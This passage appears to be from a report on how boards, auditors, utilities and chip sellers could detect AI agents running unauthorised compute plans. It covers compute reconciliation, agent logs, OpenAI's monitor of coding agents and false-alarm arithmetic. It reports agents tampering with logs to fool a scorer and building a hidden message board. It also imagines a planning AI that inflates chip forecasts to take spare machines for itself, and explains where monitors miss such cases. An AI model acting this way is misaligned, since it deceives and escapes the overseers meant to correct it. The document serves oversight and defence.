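*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity in a company have a human owner who is accountable "in substance, not merely form". It calls the danger of oversight in name only "Human Oversight Nominalism". A board can check for this by asking the person who approved a project to explain it without an AI's help. A chip seller could make a similar check before a large order.

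The questions should cover the decision as well as the machines, such as why the project has 1,000 chips and not 500, who would complain if half of them stood idle, and what would have made the approver say no. Someone who took part in a real decision usually remembers a rejected option or a colleague who objected.

Plenty of executives sign for equipment they can't explain, so a bad answer proves little. The interviewer should check a good answer by picking one or two claims and looking for support that predates the AI's proposal or comes from somebody who had not seen it. If the approver says the sales team had waited days for forecasts, the interviewer can ask the team, and there should be complaints from that time.

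A board can do this in an hour or two, before spending any money. It works badly if the approver learns the questions in advance and asks an AI to prepare the answers, though even that might make them read the proposal more carefully.

### Comparing the machines with the budget

In compute reconciliation, an auditor compares the computing capacity that managers approved with what the company bought, what it installed and what its machines are doing. The auditor can check the purchases from invoices and the installation by visiting the site, but it is harder to check what the machines are doing.

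Over a 30-day month, the 1,000 H100 chips in the 2-megawatt warehouse hall provide 720,000 chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. In this hypothetical example, the job records assign 480,000 of these to work that managers recognise and list the other 240,000 as idle.

The electricity meter provides a second check. The hall would use 1,440 megawatt-hours in the month at full load. If idle equipment drew a quarter of its full power, the meter should show about 1,080. A reading of 1,400 would mean that most of the supposedly idle machines had been working.

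That comparison would miss unapproved work running under an approved name. Whoever starts a job usually chooses its label, so a program called "sales forecast" could be doing something else. To check for this, the auditor can pick some large jobs at random and ask the people responsible to show what the jobs produced. If an AI administers the machines, the auditor should get the meter readings from the utility and the invoices from the chip seller.

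Many mismatches will have innocent causes. Engineers forget to record tests they run, and programs keep running for weeks after people stop needing the results. The company should start by checking the machines it already has, because waiting for the new hall to open would make the check late.

### Logs and reports from workers

An agent's logs may show when it first suggested buying machines and the reason it gave, which permits and invoices don't contain. But of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only ten provided both visible reasoning and detailed records of their actions. Another 12 either offered users no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached a limit.

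A company should also keep a copy of its logs where its agents can't change it. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer.

Someone also has to recognise what the records mean. Mollick describes an earlier message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026 on a service for downloading software. Staff erased it while rebuilding the service, without understanding how the agents were using it, and the agents built another two months later.

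OpenAI has an automatic system that reviews the work of its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to review them all. None of the real alerts reached the highest level, which is for rare problems such as coherent scheming.

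The system also flagged everything that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but the misbehaviour employees notice and report is probably the least subtle. There were no real cases at the top level, so we can't tell from the figures how often the system would catch one. The system also monitors coding, so it might never flag an agent that exaggerated a forecast in a slide presentation.

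The employees' reports were useful partly because OpenAI could compare its monitor with them. A building project could have a similar reporting line, open to subcontractors and couriers as well as the customer's staff. Reports should go to a human outside the project, because an AI agent that runs the work schedule might also handle the complaints.

A single report would rarely be strong evidence. If an electrician mentioned that nobody on site had ever met the client, the client would most likely just be busy. If the cooling engineer and the landlord said the same, that would be a good reason to trace whose plan the project serves. A reporting line for gig workers would probably receive mostly complaints about money. For example, when one of two researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar, tested a RentAHuman listing by following an Instagram page and sending proof, the customer never accepted the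 application or paid.

### What each party could notice

| Party | Could notice | Would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Nobody on site has met the client, or instructions keep contradicting one another | Who approved the hall, and why |
| Contractor | The client changes the size without a reason, or nobody can answer a question that is not in the documents | Whether the customer needs the machines |
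| Utility | The hall uses far more power than its declared activity should need | What the machines are running |
| Chip seller | The order is out of proportion to the business, or nobody can discuss it | What happens to the chips after delivery |
| Company board | The forecast is far above measured use, or only the AI supports it | Whether the records it receives are complete and honest |

The board is in the best position to find out whose plan a project serves, because it can order measurements, read the agent's logs and stop the project. But it normally works from papers that managers prepare, and the managers may have asked the same AI to draft them. A board member who wanted to be sure would have to send someone to look at the machines.

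The outsiders could learn more by sharing what they know, but they have good reasons not to. Utilities and chip sellers owe their customers confidentiality, and a contractor that discussed its clients' plans would lose business. A lender or auditor can sometimes collect evidence from several of these companies as a condition of its work. Otherwise, getting that evidence might take a court order, which requires more than a vague suspicion.

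### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is very rare. In a hypothetical example, suppose investigators screen 5,000 data-centre projects, and exactly one serves an unauthorised compute plan. Their test has a 90% chance of flagging that project and a 1% chance of flagging each lawful one.

One percent of 4,999 lawful projects is about 50 false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged project is the real one:

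(0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 4,999) ≈ 0.018

So a flagged project has about a 1.8% chance of being a real case, up from 0.02% before the test. That makes the test informative, but anyone who treated a flag as proof would be wrong about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the investigators apply a second test to the flagged projects. It also catches 90% of real cases, has a 5% false alarm rate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. About 2.5 of the 50 lawful projects would fail again:

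(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 4,999) ≈ 0.24

The chance rises to about 24%. That is more than enough to justify a careful investigation, though the odds are still three to one that the company is innocent. Requiring both tests would also miss the real project 19% of the time.

The result depends on how common real cases are, which nobody knows. If only one project in 500,000 were a real case, a project that failed both tests would have about a 0.3% chance of being real. No case is publicly known, so every alarm today might be false.

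#### When two tests are really one

The chance rises to 24% only if the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose one reviewer compares a company's forecast with its budget, and another compares the same forecast with its chip order. A typing error in the forecast that sets off the first alarm will probably set off the second. If all 50 false alarms came from errors in shared records, and the second test repeated every result of the first, the chance would stay at 1.8%. If half of the false alarms came from such errors, it would rise only to about 3%.

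A shared AI adviser can cause the opposite mistake, in which both tests pass a project they should have stopped. A company might use one agent to forecast its need for chips while its auditor uses another to review the forecast. If both run on the same model, and that model tends to overestimate demand, the auditor's agent may accept the inflated forecast. Counting false alarms wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the tests would raise no alarm.

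Someone who asks a second AI to check an AI's forecast could easily consult the same model twice by accident. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so agents from two different brands may run on the same model. A measurement by an engineer who has not seen the forecast is a better second test than another AI's opinion of it.

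Companies could test their own checks by staging cases, as airports test screeners with dummy weapons. With the board's agreement, someone could add unneeded machines to a few purchase proposals and count how many of those proposals the reviewers catch. This would measure how well reviewers detect exaggerated orders, though a capable AI might write a more convincing proposal than the tester.

### The warehouse hall under an outside agent

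An AI agent with no legitimate employer could be behind the 2-megawatt hall, working through a shell company with a human director. After a few months of dealing with a client who writes constantly and never visits, the contractor may suspect an AI. But some human clients behave the same way, so this behavior doesn't establish that an AI is directing the project.

Tracing the instructions leads quickly to the director, a real person who signed the lease. But the director has never met whoever sends the instructions and cannot explain where the $55 million came from, so the trace has not found a principal.

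The director's approval doesn't show that the project serves the director's plan, either. The director signed every document but did not control the money and could not have refused without losing the job. If asked what the machines will run in their first month, the director can only repeat what was in the emails.

The hall therefore does badly on three of the four questions, and a bank, landlord or chip seller could discover most of this before any chips arrive. They still couldn't tell whether the hidden party was an AI or a person, because the trail leads to the same director either way. A chip seller can refuse the order without knowing, but an investigator would need the payment records and the accounts that sent the emails to decide whether this was an unauthorised compute plan or ordinary concealment by a human.

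### The same hall under a trusted AI

In the second version, the established furniture company owns the hall. Its planning AI has exaggerated the company's need for machines so that the AI can have the spare ones for itself.

Everybody knows that an AI planned the project, since the company bought the AI to do such planning. The principal is the furniture company, as every contractor can confirm. The board discussed the proposal, approved a budget and recorded its reasons. The answers to the first three questions are reassuring and, as far as anyone at the company knows, accurate.

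Only the question about independent understanding could reveal the problem. Suppose the existing forecasts use 20 rented chips for six hours a night, or 120 chip-hours a day. The new hall would provide 24,000 chip-hours a day, 200 times as much. A board member who compared the two figures would want to know what the extra machines were for, and better forecasts would be a poor explanation.

A smaller exaggeration would be much harder to find. The AI might recommend 1,000 H100s when the company needed only 800. Competent engineers could disagree by that much in good faith, yet the 200 spare chips would be enough to run three copies of a five-terabyte model. Before construction, there might be no way to tell the exaggeration from an honest mistake.

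After the hall opened, an auditor could check what the extra 200 chips were doing. If they were idle, the AI might simply have been wrong. If they were running work that no employee had asked for, the company would know what had happened, but it would need the agent's logs to learn whether the AI had planned this from the start.

This version is harder to investigate than the shell company, where an investigator can notice that a responsible person is missing. Here the investigator has to show that a belief everyone at the company honestly holds is wrong, using records the AI may have helped prepare.

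The company's one advantage over an outside investigator is that it needs nobody's permission to measure its own machines, limit the AI's access to them or cancel the order. But it has little reason to do any of this while the forecasts keep arriving and the sales look good.

### What the checks would cost

With the illustrative 1% false alarm rate, about 50 honest companies would have to explain themselves, which could delay their projects. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, leaving the finished warehouse hall idle for two weeks would waste about $400,000, and 50 such delays would waste $20 million.

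Investigators can avoid most of this by starting early with the easiest checks. They could first phone the person who approved the project, without halting construction. If that call worked as well as the second test in the example, only two or three honest companies would face a full review.

The burden would fall more heavily on some honest people than on others. A founder who writes emails with AI because English is their third language could look like a hidden agent, and so could a deaf client who avoids phone calls. New companies could also look suspicious, because they often have no trading history, no office and one director who does everything. Investigators would have to accept more than one kind of proof, such as a site visit in place of a call.

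Reading electricians' private messages would seriously invade their privacy and would probably reveal very little. The customer's budget papers and machine records are a better place to look. Heavy monitoring could also discourage workers from using a reporting line. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that linking agents to named users could hinder whistleblowing by reducing anonymity.

A first alarm would be wrong more than 50 times for every time it was right, so it justifies asking a company questions but hardly justifies refusing to sell it chips or connect it to the grid. Investigators should keep the company's name private while they ask. A small firm could lose customers and loans over a rumour that a hidden AI was running it, even if a ten-minute conversation would have cleared the firm.
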